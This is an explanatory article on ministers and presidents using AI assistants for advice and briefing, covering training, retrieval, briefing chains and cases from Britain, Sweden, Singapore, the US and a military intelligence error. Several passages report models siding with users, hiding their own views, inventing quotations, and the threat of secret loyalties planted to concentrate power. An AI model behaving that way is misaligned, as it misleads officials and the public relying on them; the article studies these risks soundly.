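# Senior officials' use of AI assistants as advisers and information filters

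## AI assistants and how advice reaches a senior official

An AI assistant is a chatbot or built-in writing tool that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce the next piece of text, which is how it answers, summarises and drafts. Senior officials are heads of government, ministers, legislators and top civil servants, whose decisions bind other people. Since 2023 they have used these assistants to ask for advice, shorten papers and draft text. Some governments now give their whole workforce access to a small number of these assistants.

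Senior officials have long depended on other people to read for them, and political scientists have studied how that goes wrong. An AI assistant takes over some of the reading. A private company usually supplies it, and the official usually knows little about how it arrives at an answer. This could give a few parties a new means of influence over public decisions, depending partly on how the assistant is engineered and partly on office routine.

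### How an assistant produces an answer

When a minister's aide asks an assistant for a page on whether to tax sugary drinks, much of what shapes that page happened months earlier, in training. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet, through the model and adjust it when it predicts the next word badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns grammar, facts and common arguments this way, but *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) points out that what is absent from the training text is largely absent from the output. An assistant will probably cover a drinks tax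 in less depth for a country that few people write about than for Britain.

Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples, then rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others, often using people's ratings. This turns a text predictor into something that follows instructions and declines certain requests. It also affects how the model handles questions with no correct answer, which ministers often face.

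*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 such questions. The researchers first forced each model to pick a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked it to argue for a stated side, or to help a user who already leaned one way think the question through. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength, but they responded differently to the leaning user. On 50 public-policy questions, three models mostly went along with the user, Grok 4.6 pushed towards the side it had picked, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in roughly 88% of replies. Since every model had shown that it could argue against the side it had picked, the researchers attributed the differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them. Two other language models scored the replies and the users were scripted, so the study measures what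 models write and does not show whether a reader would change course.

When the aide types the question, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the assistant's operator has written and the user normally never sees. Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, a practitioner's walkthrough of Microsoft's workplace assistant, describes a component that joins these instructions to the user's question before anything reaches the model.

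The software also fetches documents for the model to use, which engineers call retrieval and Microsoft calls grounding. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, the assistant can draw on the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, but only on material the user already has permission to open. To search the web, the software generates a query of a few words from the request and sends it to Bing, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*. The page on the drinks tax may therefore be based on a search query that the aide did not write.

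The model then splits its input into tokens, which are mostly word fragments, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Because the choice is random, the same question can produce different answers. Newer "reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Microsoft runs security, compliance and other checks on Copilot's answer before the user sees it.

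Generating text token by token does not test whether a sentence is true, so models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present a false statement or an invented source as fact. Retrieval helps by giving the user citations, but someone still has to check them.

### The briefing chain

Information passes through analysts, aides and private offices before a senior official reads it. In Britain the basic briefing document is the submission, in which a policy team of civil servants sets out formal advice and requests a decision, according to a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Special advisers, the minister's political appointees, may get involved early. The Institute advises them to meet the policy team and raise missing points before the submission goes to the minister.

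The advice then reaches the private office, the small team of civil servants around the minister. A secretary of state's private office typically has between five and 18 staff. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministers' private offices*, they check the quality of the advice in the minister's "red box" of papers, summarise it and choose what the minister sees first. Many private secretaries add their own thoughts. Ministers who sit in the House of Lords rarely have a separate parliamentary staff and depend almost entirely on this office.

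Ministers see little of the earlier stages. *Submissions of authority*, a critical insider's account in Civil Service World, describes drafts circulating in a department for months while most ministers have no idea how long the process takes. It also criticises the format for rewarding people who write well, whether or not their proposals would work. An assistant makes fluent prose easy to produce, so good writing is now even weaker evidence to a minister of the thought behind it.

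The White House staff secretary is the American equivalent of the private office's gatekeeper. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024), which draws on interviews with people who held the job, calls it the "last substantive control point before papers reach the Oval Office". The staff secretary decides which memos go in and whether a particular colleague's view is pertinent. The job also involves managing format and timing. Richard Nixon hated decision memos longer than a page. James Cicconi, who served George H. W. Bush, learned to hold back long analytical papers until the weekend at Camp David, when the president had time to write in the margins.

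The people who do these jobs exercise power, even though the work looks clerical. An official can choose only among the options on the page, and will weigh them largely by the reasons someone else kept in. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", a line that Mallinson (2024) uses to teach agenda setting, the study of how some problems get attention and others do not. Someone who shortens a paper from forty pages to one is defining alternatives, even if they don't mean to influence the decision.

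Intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war shows how much damage this can do even when nobody is scheming. The US presidential commission that investigated it, in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), mainly blamed poor collection and analysis. But it also faulted the President's Daily Brief, a set of articles given to the president each morning. The articles were too short to convey doubt or nuance, and repeated reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from a single source. Serious doubts about "Curveball", the informant behind most of the claims about mobile biological weapons plants, circulated inside the intelligence agencies but never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak material from his speech to the United Nations at the time. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts.

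Governments have developed remedies for this. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, wanted leaders to ensure that each serious option has an advocate and to even out the advocates' resources. He also wanted the person who runs the process not to give advice, because the two roles conflict. Jerry Jones, staff secretary to Nixon and Gerald Ford, described a rougher version to interviewers. He said a staff secretary must send a brilliant idea "to its natural enemies", so a Treasury proposal goes to Commerce and a Domestic Council proposal goes to the budget office. If they cannot kill it, he said, the president should hear it. Both remedies work only if the rival offices think differently.

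### Two routes into the chain

A senior official can put questions to an AI assistant directly, as a number of presidents and ministers have done. An assistant's output can also reach the official indirectly, when more junior staff use one to search, summarise or draft, and the official reads the result as the work of the department.

An official who consults an assistant directly at least knows that a machine produced the answer, but judging the answer's worth is harder. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) compares the assistant with a human adviser, whose record, affiliations and commitments a politician can weigh. Politicians cannot inspect a model's training data or the goals of its post-training.

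In their experiment, they gave six models 15 Romanian legislative changes, asked for the likely official justification of each, and had a language model compare the results with the real memoranda. The three best models averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness. All six did well on standard material, such as laws that carry out EU directives, but produced plausible, unfounded reasons for politically unusual proposals. Fifteen texts is a small sample, but the pattern is awkward for a legislator, who could get a run of good answers on routine bills and have no warning that the answer on an unusual one is unfounded.

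The direct route also changes what human advisers do. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who must recommend a figure without knowing whether the decision-maker will also consult an assistant. The more likely the consultation, the stronger the adviser's incentive to adjust the figure to offset the assistant's expected advice. This incentive is weak if the decision-maker trusts the assistant so little that there is little to correct, or so much that correction is useless.

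In a hypothetical case, an adviser thinks the right figure is 10 and expects the assistant to suggest 6. If the official is certain to consult the assistant and average the two figures, the adviser can recommend 14 to bring the official to 10. If there is only a 50% chance that the official consults it, recommending 10.8 minimizes the expected squared error. At the same 50% chance, the best recommendation is about 10.4 if the official would give the assistant's figure 90% of the weight, and about 10.2 if the official would give it 10%. In all three of these 50% cases, an official who doesn't consult the assistant still receives a figure that the adviser has raised to offset the assistant's.

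AI advice that reaches an official through staff leaves fewer traces. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (David I., 2026) looked for them by running software that flags machine-written text on public documents from ten government-related sources, including Chinese ones. The signal was close to zero in all ten in 2021, but by 2026 four showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. Because the software detects wording, it cannot show whether an aide used a model to tidy up a finished argument or took the argument itself from the model. The study also covered only public documents, not the private papers in a minister's red box.

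Staff may not always notice how much they rely on AI tools. Fourie and colleagues warn of dependency on systems that are switched on by default and whose terms can change without notice. In Copilot, the feature that draws on a user's work data is on by default for users with the add-on licence. Microsoft advertises that this feature helps the assistant understand "what matters right now" and helps the user work out what to do next, much as a private office does for a minister when it sorts the red box.

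The same model's advice can also reach an official by more than one route. A minister who doubts a submission may ask an assistant to check it, without knowing that the policy team drafted it with the same model. The Treasury and a department that opposes it may also have both used that model. The minister then receives what look like two separate opinions but are really one, much as happened with the daily reports on Iraq.

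### The claim in five conditions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that if AI persuades better than people do, power could flow to its suppliers, even when all users have equal access. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with seizures of power, considers the possibility of secret loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*. These are hidden dispositions that somebody deliberately puts into a model to make it serve a particular person or group. Forethought recommends auditing models for them and advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

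The claim, as applied to senior officials, is that the assistants they share form a concentrated channel through which one party could influence many decision-makers at once. This is true only if five conditions are met together: reach, effect, control, concentration and weak oversight. The extent to which each is met is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between countries and between the two routes. If assistants swayed many offices but nobody could control the direction, for example, the result would be shared mistakes, which are a serious but different problem.

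*Reach* means that officials use assistants on matters that bear on decisions. A summary of a consultation on drinks taxes counts, whether the minister or an aide asked for it, but help with a birthday message does not. Licence and login figures are poor measures of reach because they do not record the task.

The *effect* condition is that an assistant's answers shift the official's judgement. In the persuasion study, the AI's influence on participants had shrunk after five to ten months but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' influence was not. Ministers may be influenced less than the participants because they also hear from colleagues, lobbyists and the press on the same question, but they may have only ten minutes for a subject that is entirely new to them. A summary could also shift judgement through what it omits, which is hard to capture in an experiment on open persuasion.

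*Control* requires someone who can set the direction of the answers. This could be the developer through training, the operator through the system prompt, or anyone who can alter the material the assistant retrieves. Pradhan and colleagues' results are relevant because they trace differences in advice to training. But a developer that produced a slant by accident may not be able to produce a chosen slant on a chosen subject without making the assistant noticeably worse at everything else.

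*Concentration* requires that a few systems serve many offices, and product names are a poor guide to whether they do. One product can switch between several models, as Microsoft notes of Copilot Chat, and products from different companies can run on the same model. Even separate models may have been trained on much the same text. Lucau and Voicu raise this concern about their own method, in which a model that checks another may miss the failures both models share.

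The last condition is *weak oversight*, meaning that existing checks would miss the influence. Many people who know the subject see a submission, and some have reasons to attack it, so they may notice an assistant's slant as they would a lobbyist's. But it could be difficult to detect from the text alone. When models criticised the user's position, 85% of the replies did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. Ministral 14B followed users' politics most closely, but Pradhan and colleagues could still use its internal activity to identify the side it had picked, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%. They could do this only for the three models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For the other three they had only the answers, as a private office would.

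## Presidents, prime ministers and ministers who consult chatbots themselves

Little is public about what leaders type into chatbots. A complete log of questions and answers exists for one British minister. A few other leaders have described their own use, but these first-hand accounts are selective. The most consequential case, an Oval Office conversation about Venezuela, is known from an anonymous official's account.

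### A minister's complete log

In February 2025, somebody used the Freedom of Information Act to request the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then Britain's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. His department published them a month later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions he asked in his official capacity, with the full answers.

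A wrong answer to most of Kyle's questions would have done little harm. He began by giving his job title and asking which podcasts would reach a wide audience suited to his responsibilities. ChatGPT suggested four. When he asked which had the most listeners, ChatGPT replied that the figures were not public. It gave a total of over 140 million downloads for *The Naked Scientists* and no number for *The Infinite Monkey Cage*, then recommended either. He asked twice, in slightly different words, what digital inclusion means. He also asked for an explanation of antimatter for someone with no scientific background, and a succinct way to explain "quantum". The quantum answer mentioned superposition, entanglement and quantisation without explaining them, so it was probably not much help.

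Kyle's remaining question, on policy, was why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The answer listed ten barriers: poor understanding of AI, cost, lack of skills, weak infrastructure and data, doubts about the return on investment, regulatory and ethical worries, resistance to change, a shortage of tailored products, too little government support and a focus on the short term. It also suggested five remedies, which he had not asked for: awareness campaigns, affordable ready-made products for small firms, government grants and subsidies, training, and collaboration with technology companies.

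OpenAI sells AI to businesses, and Kyle's department makes policy for companies like OpenAI. If an OpenAI lobbyist had handed him the same list, he would have known who wrote it and could have allowed for their interests. ChatGPT's answer read like a neutral reference entry, although it cited no sources or figures and all five remedies would tend to help companies sell AI.

The answer also assumed that slow adoption is a problem to fix. The entry on cost came closest to another view, as it said the sums "may not seem favourable" to firms with narrow profit margins. But the answer did not mention that some of those firms might be right to wait, or that the government could reasonably leave them alone. A civil servant's submission on the same subject would usually include the option of doing nothing.

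None of this shows that OpenAI trained the model to favour its own industry. Kyle assumed in his question that adoption was slow, and a model trained on business reports and consultants' articles will probably repeat their usual explanations. To test for bias, a researcher could put the same question to several companies' models, ask each whether small firms are right to be cautious, and check whether ChatGPT's answers favour adoption more than the others do. That test would miss a slant common to all the models, and every company that sells an AI assistant gains if more businesses adopt AI.

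The log doesn't show that the answer changed policy either. Kyle asked no follow-up question on the subject. Grants and training schemes are such common proposals that if they appeared in a later policy, no one could infer from that where the idea came from. The log also has no dates and doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT. It leaves out any other chatbots he may have used and anything he asked in a private capacity.

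Kyle stated his job title in the first of the seven questions. If ministers tell a chatbot who they are, a supplier that wanted to answer them differently from other people would not need to work out their identity. There is no sign that OpenAI answered ministers differently, but nobody could detect this from a single user's log. Detecting it would require asking the same question with and without the job title and comparing the answers.

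### What leaders report about their own use

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he used AI assistants "quite often", and named ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat. PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* quotes him as saying he uses them "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". He said he asks what others have done and whether "we" should "think the complete opposite". According to VnExpress' *AI in government?*, he also told the newspaper that other members of his cabinet use AI in their daily work and that it could be very useful to experts and advisers.

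A model asked what other governments have done may invent an example, but an aide can check the answer. Whether to think the opposite is a matter of argument, and the answer probably depends on how the request is phrased. The models that Pradhan and colleagues tested would argue either side on request, but half of them tended to go along with a user who already leaned one way. A prime minister will therefore probably learn more by asking for the best case against his plan than by describing the plan and asking whether it is any good. Kristersson's description fits both ways of asking, and he named no decision on which he had sought a second opinion.

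Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University, warned that the more the Swedish prime minister relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk that he would trust it too much. She also argued that AI cannot form meaningful opinions about politics and only reflects its data and its creators' biases, according to Mothership's *Swedish prime minister roasted for using ChatGPT 'quite often' for 2nd opinion*. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. In the tabloid Aftonbladet, the writer Signe Krantz complained that chatbots write what the user seems to want, and asked why the prime minister did not turn to his large, well-paid staff of experts.

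Others worried about where his questions went. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned against putting sensitive information into ChatGPT. Jakob Ohlsson, a consultant and AI enthusiast writing in the newspaper Expressen, called Kristersson's approach "amateurish". The prime minister, he wrote, was feeding his political thoughts into a model he did not understand, which belonged to a company he did not control, in a country with an uncertain political future. (This applies to ChatGPT much more than to Le Chat.)

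Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them "more as a ballpark". Tobias Wikström defended Kristersson in a Dagens industri editorial, arguing that he was right about the technology and of course understood that he could not trust its answers.

Samuelsson's reply does not fully answer Ohlsson's objection. Ohlsson argued that a competent analyst can piece together a government's strategy from small clues, and a question can be a clue even if it contains no secrets. A prime minister who asks how other countries have abolished a particular tax reveals that he is thinking about abolishing it.

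The precaution also makes the chatbot's answers less informed. A second opinion from a doctor is valuable because the second doctor examines the same patient. If Kristersson keeps confidential material out of his prompts, the chatbot has to answer without much of what his advisers know. It can still turn up a precedent or an argument that they missed, which he can then ask them about. That is a sensible way to use a source he does not trust, as long as he continues to distrust it. Dignum predicted that he would come to trust it, but neither she nor his defenders had evidence about how his habits were changing.

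Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a much fuller account of his own use in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026). A retired eye surgeon who assembles watches and reprograms appliances, he had put together his own assistant about three months before the speech. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, using an agent program called NanoClaw, and he types or speaks to it through WhatsApp. Anthropic's model Claude generates the text. A separate memory holds speeches, transcripts and other material he has selected, which the software can search by meaning as well as by keyword.

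Balakrishnan was visiting 12 countries that month and expected to meet hundreds of people. He wanted to be able to look up a fact anywhere and follow it as far as he liked. He said language models were also useful for drafting briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. He added that Claude had generated the presentation he was giving. His dream was for the assistant to answer supplementary questions in Parliament, though he was not sure this would be legal.

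He enters only public material, so a hacker would get little more than his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. He chose NanoClaw partly because its code is short enough for him to read and it runs inside a container, which limits the damage when something breaks. He also told the audience that people in authority can delegate work but not accountability, and that nobody can outsource their understanding.

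This arrangement gives Balakrishnan more control than Kyle or Kristersson had, because he chooses the documents himself, which removes one way for somebody else to steer the answers. Anthropic still trains the model, though, and that training affects what a brief includes and leaves out. Balakrishnan also said he had stocked the memory particularly with his own contributions, so the assistant may tend to repeat his own views to him before a meeting where he needs someone else's. After three months he had "not dared to switch it off", even to install a new version, which he put on a second computer. He offered this as proof that the assistant was useful, but it also shows how quickly he came to depend on it.

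According to Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a political dispute. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

### Donald Trump's reported session with Grok

Donald Trump has been much less forthcoming. On 13 September 2026, on the flight home from a golf tournament in Ireland, he told reporters on Air Force One, "I use AI. Yes, I do." When they pressed him on how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (Raw Story, *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires*, 2026).

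Less than three weeks later, TIME magazine published *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), which reported that Elon Musk had returned to the Oval Office for a secret meeting in December 2025, and that Trump had spent hours asking Grok, Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. US forces were then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of carrying drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and very unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The next month Trump ordered the operation that seized Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told the magazine that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

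The account of the session comes from one official who was present (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). TIME does not name the official, and no transcript is public. An eyewitness is a good source for whether the conversation took place, but a poorer one for its exact wording. Grok may have added warnings that the official forgot or left out, and Trump may have asked other questions about Venezuela.

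Others soon made stronger claims than TIME had. A TechCrunch headline said Grok had "reportedly" encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. In a letter demanding that Trump preserve his chatbot records, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) told him that he had consulted Grok but not Congress on the deployment. TIME reported that Trump asked Grok to predict how people would react. It did not report that he asked whether to go ahead, or that Grok recommended doing so.

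*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, says no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already using force against Venezuelan boats, and his question treated Maduro's capture as a possibility, so the idea probably did not come from Grok. The answer could still have made him more comfortable with a plan he already favoured. Whether it did depends on what his generals, diplomats and intelligence agencies were telling him that month, which TIME's passage does not cover.

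The reported answer was thin advice on a military operation. It predicted that many people would celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler, which was fairly safe and would have been true even if many others had fought back. It left out who would govern afterwards, how many people might die and whether the operation was lawful. Asking Grok as well would do little harm if a president had already read a proper briefing on those subjects. But Trump seems to have treated the celebrations as a successful test of Grok, and one correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence that it will answer a harder one correctly.

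This case differs from the others because Musk was present. Kyle consulted the product of a company that his department dealt with, but nobody from OpenAI was with him. Trump reportedly questioned Grok in a meeting with its owner, who had also been his adviser. There is no report that Musk influenced the answers, but if he heard the question about Maduro, he learned weeks before the capture that the president was considering it. A supplier can learn about a government's plans from its leaders' questions even if it doesn't influence their decisions.

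### What leaders ask, and what stays hidden

| Official | Assistant | Known requests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle, Britain | ChatGPT | Podcasts, definitions, explanations of science, reasons for slow AI adoption | Full log from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Ulf Kristersson, Sweden | ChatGPT, Le Chat | Precedents and opposing views | His own words, in PC Gamer |
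| Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore | Claude, in a system he assembled | Facts, briefs, speeches, parliamentary answers | His own speech, Balakrishnan |
| Lee Jae Myung, South Korea | Gemini | Legal facts | The answer he published and his office's statement, in Han |
| Donald Trump, United States | Grok | His presidency and legacy, Venezuelans' reaction to Maduro's capture | An anonymous official, in Goddard |

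The most common requests are for facts and explanations. Requests for help with wording also recur, and Kyle's question about "quantum" was partly one of these, since he wanted something he could say to other people. A private office or a speechwriter would otherwise do both kinds of work. Requests that bear directly on a decision are rarer: Kyle's question about small businesses, Kristersson's second opinions and Trump's question about Venezuela. These three cases show that leaders do consult assistants on policy, but there is no evidence of how much weight the answers carried in any of them.

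These five officials used assistants from five different suppliers. That is some evidence against one company already having influence over most leaders, but five people are far too few to settle the question. Leaders who choose their own chatbots may also, as a group, use more suppliers than departments that buy one product for everybody.

All five cases became public in 2025 or 2026, and they are a poor guide to how many leaders use chatbots or what most of them ask. Leaders who volunteer the information are probably keener on the technology than their colleagues, and they can choose which uses to mention. Balakrishnan described his homemade assistant at a conference for AI engineers, an audience likely to admire it. The reaction to Kristersson's admission gave other leaders a reason to keep quiet, and PC Gamer's reporter thought he should probably have kept it to himself. Trump refused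 to give any details.

Involuntary disclosures are biased in different ways. A freedom of information request captures dull questions as well as interesting ones. Kyle's log is therefore the best guide to everyday use, but it covers only one minister and one chatbot. Anonymous officials are more likely to describe a session about capturing a foreign president than one about podcasts, and journalists are more likely to print it. The sample therefore contains harmless uses that leaders were happy to describe and a dramatic one that somebody leaked, but it probably omits a minister who asks a chatbot whether to approve an ordinary submission.

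Some disclosures are accidental. In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a speech Burnham was about to give in Cardiff. The aide was asking how to make it "a little more emotive", according to *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, 2026). *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (New Vision, 2026) reports that a Downing Street spokesperson said the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft and that Burnham writes most of his own speeches.

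## AI drafting and summarising in the papers that officials read

Burnham's aide used ChatGPT when a draft of the speech already existed. Staff can also use an assistant earlier, to gather material, summarise it or write the first draft. When an error enters early, more people have a chance to catch it, but most of them never see the original material.

### What can change at each stage

Suppose a health ministry is considering a tax on sugary drinks and receives 2,000 responses to a public consultation. One response contains a study of a city where supermarket sales of sugary drinks fell by 8% in the first year of such a tax. The researchers warn that they had no figures from small shops and that some people may have started buying their drinks outside the city.

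A policy official begins by asking an assistant to find all the evidence in the responses about the effects of similar taxes. This is a good use of AI, since few people could read 2,000 responses attentively. But the assistant may miss the study because the study's wording doesn't match the search, and the official gets no list of what it missed. The assistant may also add something that wasn't in the responses.

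Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, had this second problem in 2025, when she attributed a quotation in a major speech to the journalist Elina Pahnke, who had never said it. Busch apologised publicly that August, the same month that Kristersson described his own use of chatbots. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* attributes the invention to ChatGPT. That summary is AI-generated, but the Swedish headlines listed below it support its main point, and one links the misquotation to a search with an AI tool.

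A senior figure at the newspaper Aftonbladet demanded that Busch's party, the Christian Democrats, publish the prompt. It would be worth seeing because it could show whether somebody asked for a real quotation and wrongly trusted one the model made up, or asked for the sort of thing Pahnke might say, which a person later mistook for a real quotation.

An invented quotation from a living journalist is one of the easier fabrications to expose, because she knows what she has said and has a reason to complain. When a model invents a statistic about drinks sales, there is no such person to object, so the official would discover the invention only by looking for the source and failing to find it.

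At the summary stage, the assistant might reduce the study to one sentence: "A similar tax cut consumption by 8%." This replaces supermarket sales with consumption, presents a fall that followed the tax as one the tax caused, and omits the shoppers who left the city. An official who checks only the number will miss these small changes, because the 8% figure is correct.

Summarising the consultation as a whole also requires deciding how much weight to give the responses. If 1,500 of the 2,000 responses are copies of one campaign letter, a summary could accurately report either that most respondents oppose the tax or that one campaign does. A civil servant who chose between them would know there was a choice, but an official who receives only the assistant's version may not.

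The draft turns the evidence into an argument for a decision. An assistant can fill gaps in that argument with reasons that nobody in the department holds, as the models did with the politically unusual proposals in Lucau and Voicu's experiment. A drinks tax is fairly ordinary, so the draft would probably be sound. The risk would be greater with a tax that exempts one region for the sake of a coalition deal.

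Burnham's aide wanted help with tone, which is also part of drafting. The Mail on Sunday published the photographs the day after the speech. Downing Street said none of ChatGPT's suggestions ended up in the speech, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). The spokesperson did not say who had written the draft.

If Downing Street is right, the episode did not change what the audience heard. Outsiders cannot easily check this without the draft, ChatGPT's answer and the final text. The request was mild, and speechwriters have always tried to move audiences, but a more emotive sentence often makes a stronger claim. For example, "This could help some families with their bills" is dull partly because it is careful. The obvious way to liven it up is to remove "could" and "some", which would turn it into a promise when a prime minister read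 it aloud.

The last stage is clearance, when a more senior official approves the paper and the private office prepares it for the minister. An assistant that has both the draft and the sources can help by comparing every figure with the original. With the draft alone, it can check little more than whether the paper contradicts itself, so a claim such as "a similar tax cut consumption by 8%" would pass. People who clear papers may also accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. If the private office uses an assistant to cut the submission to a page, that adds another round of summarising.

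### The Chinese ship report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN revealed that the report was wrong and that its author had relied on a chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

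The author was an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed retelling of CNN's story, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, into a chatbot and asked about it. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) from government databases, then misidentified the cargo.

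The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The military then made plans to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account of what its sources said. Of the four sources who knew of the episode, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other source, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked further into the report, found that the analyst had generated it with the help of AI, and discovered the chatbot's mistake. They called off the operation, and the ship continued.

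One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim that it was entirely false is hard to assess, because CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented the components, or it may have mistaken harmless industrial equipment for something more sinister, as a hurried human analyst also might. The claim about war is a judgement about what China would have done. An armed American boarding of a Chinese ship would have caused a diplomatic crisis, but a war would have required further decisions on both sides.

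All four sources are anonymous. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so they add no evidence. They also introduced small errors. For example, The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst found the mistake, but CNN reported that officials found it and that the analyst had made it.

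It is not clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its use of classified databases suggests a government system, since an ordinary commercial chatbot would have no access to them. The two may not differ much, however. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, an official familiar with the military's AI told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added. A weakness in the commercial model could then carry over into the government's version.

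The formatting probably did as much damage as the wrong answer. On an analyst's screen, a chatbot's reply is recognisable as one, and most people know that these can be wrong, but the standard format made the same claim look like the work of an intelligence organisation. If the report had stated that the identification of the cargo came from a chatbot and that nobody had confirmed it, somebody would probably have asked for a second source before the aircraft took off.

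Retrieval did not prevent the error either, because a model can draw a false conclusion from accurate documents. A reader who knows that the answer is based on intercepted communications may even trust it more.

Two years earlier, American intelligence officials had insisted that generative AI would never replace human analysts (Fortune, 2024). In the ship case, a human analyst still asked the question, read the answer and released the report, so a rule requiring human involvement was no protection. The analyst would have had to go back to the manifest and check the identification. That takes time, and analysts reportedly face growing pressure to use AI to report faster.

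The Pentagon's policy encourages this. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to "unleash experimentation", "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. Officials told CNN that tools, orders and safety standards differ across the government. Some checks that slow a report down are pointless, but officials used a slow check to save the situation.

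CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. In September, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship report and other reported failures. In a letter quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they argued that standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve that, just as none has kept human errors out of intelligence reports. An easier rule to follow, which would have covered this case, would require analysts to mark any finding that came from a model and bar anyone from acting on it without independent confirmation.

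There is no sign that anybody steered the chatbot's answer, so the case is evidence only of the answer's reach and effect. It shows that one answer could cause aircraft to be launched, even though the commanders had not asked for it and did not know it came from a machine. Someone who could choose such answers would have considerable power, though they would still have to get past the kind of check that stopped this operation.

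That check came when the military was about to board another nuclear power's ship, and the danger probably made officials look more carefully than usual. A submission on drinks taxes won't cause that kind of alarm, so if it overstates the evidence in the same way, the minister may sign it without questioning it.

### How caveats disappear

The ship report contained a false statement, but a more common failure is for a true statement to lose a qualification, such as the warning about shoppers who left the city. These small losses add up quickly, as a simple calculation shows.

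Suppose that each of the four stages (collection, summary, draft and clearance) keeps a given caveat with probability 0.9. The caveat reaches the minister only if all four keep it:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

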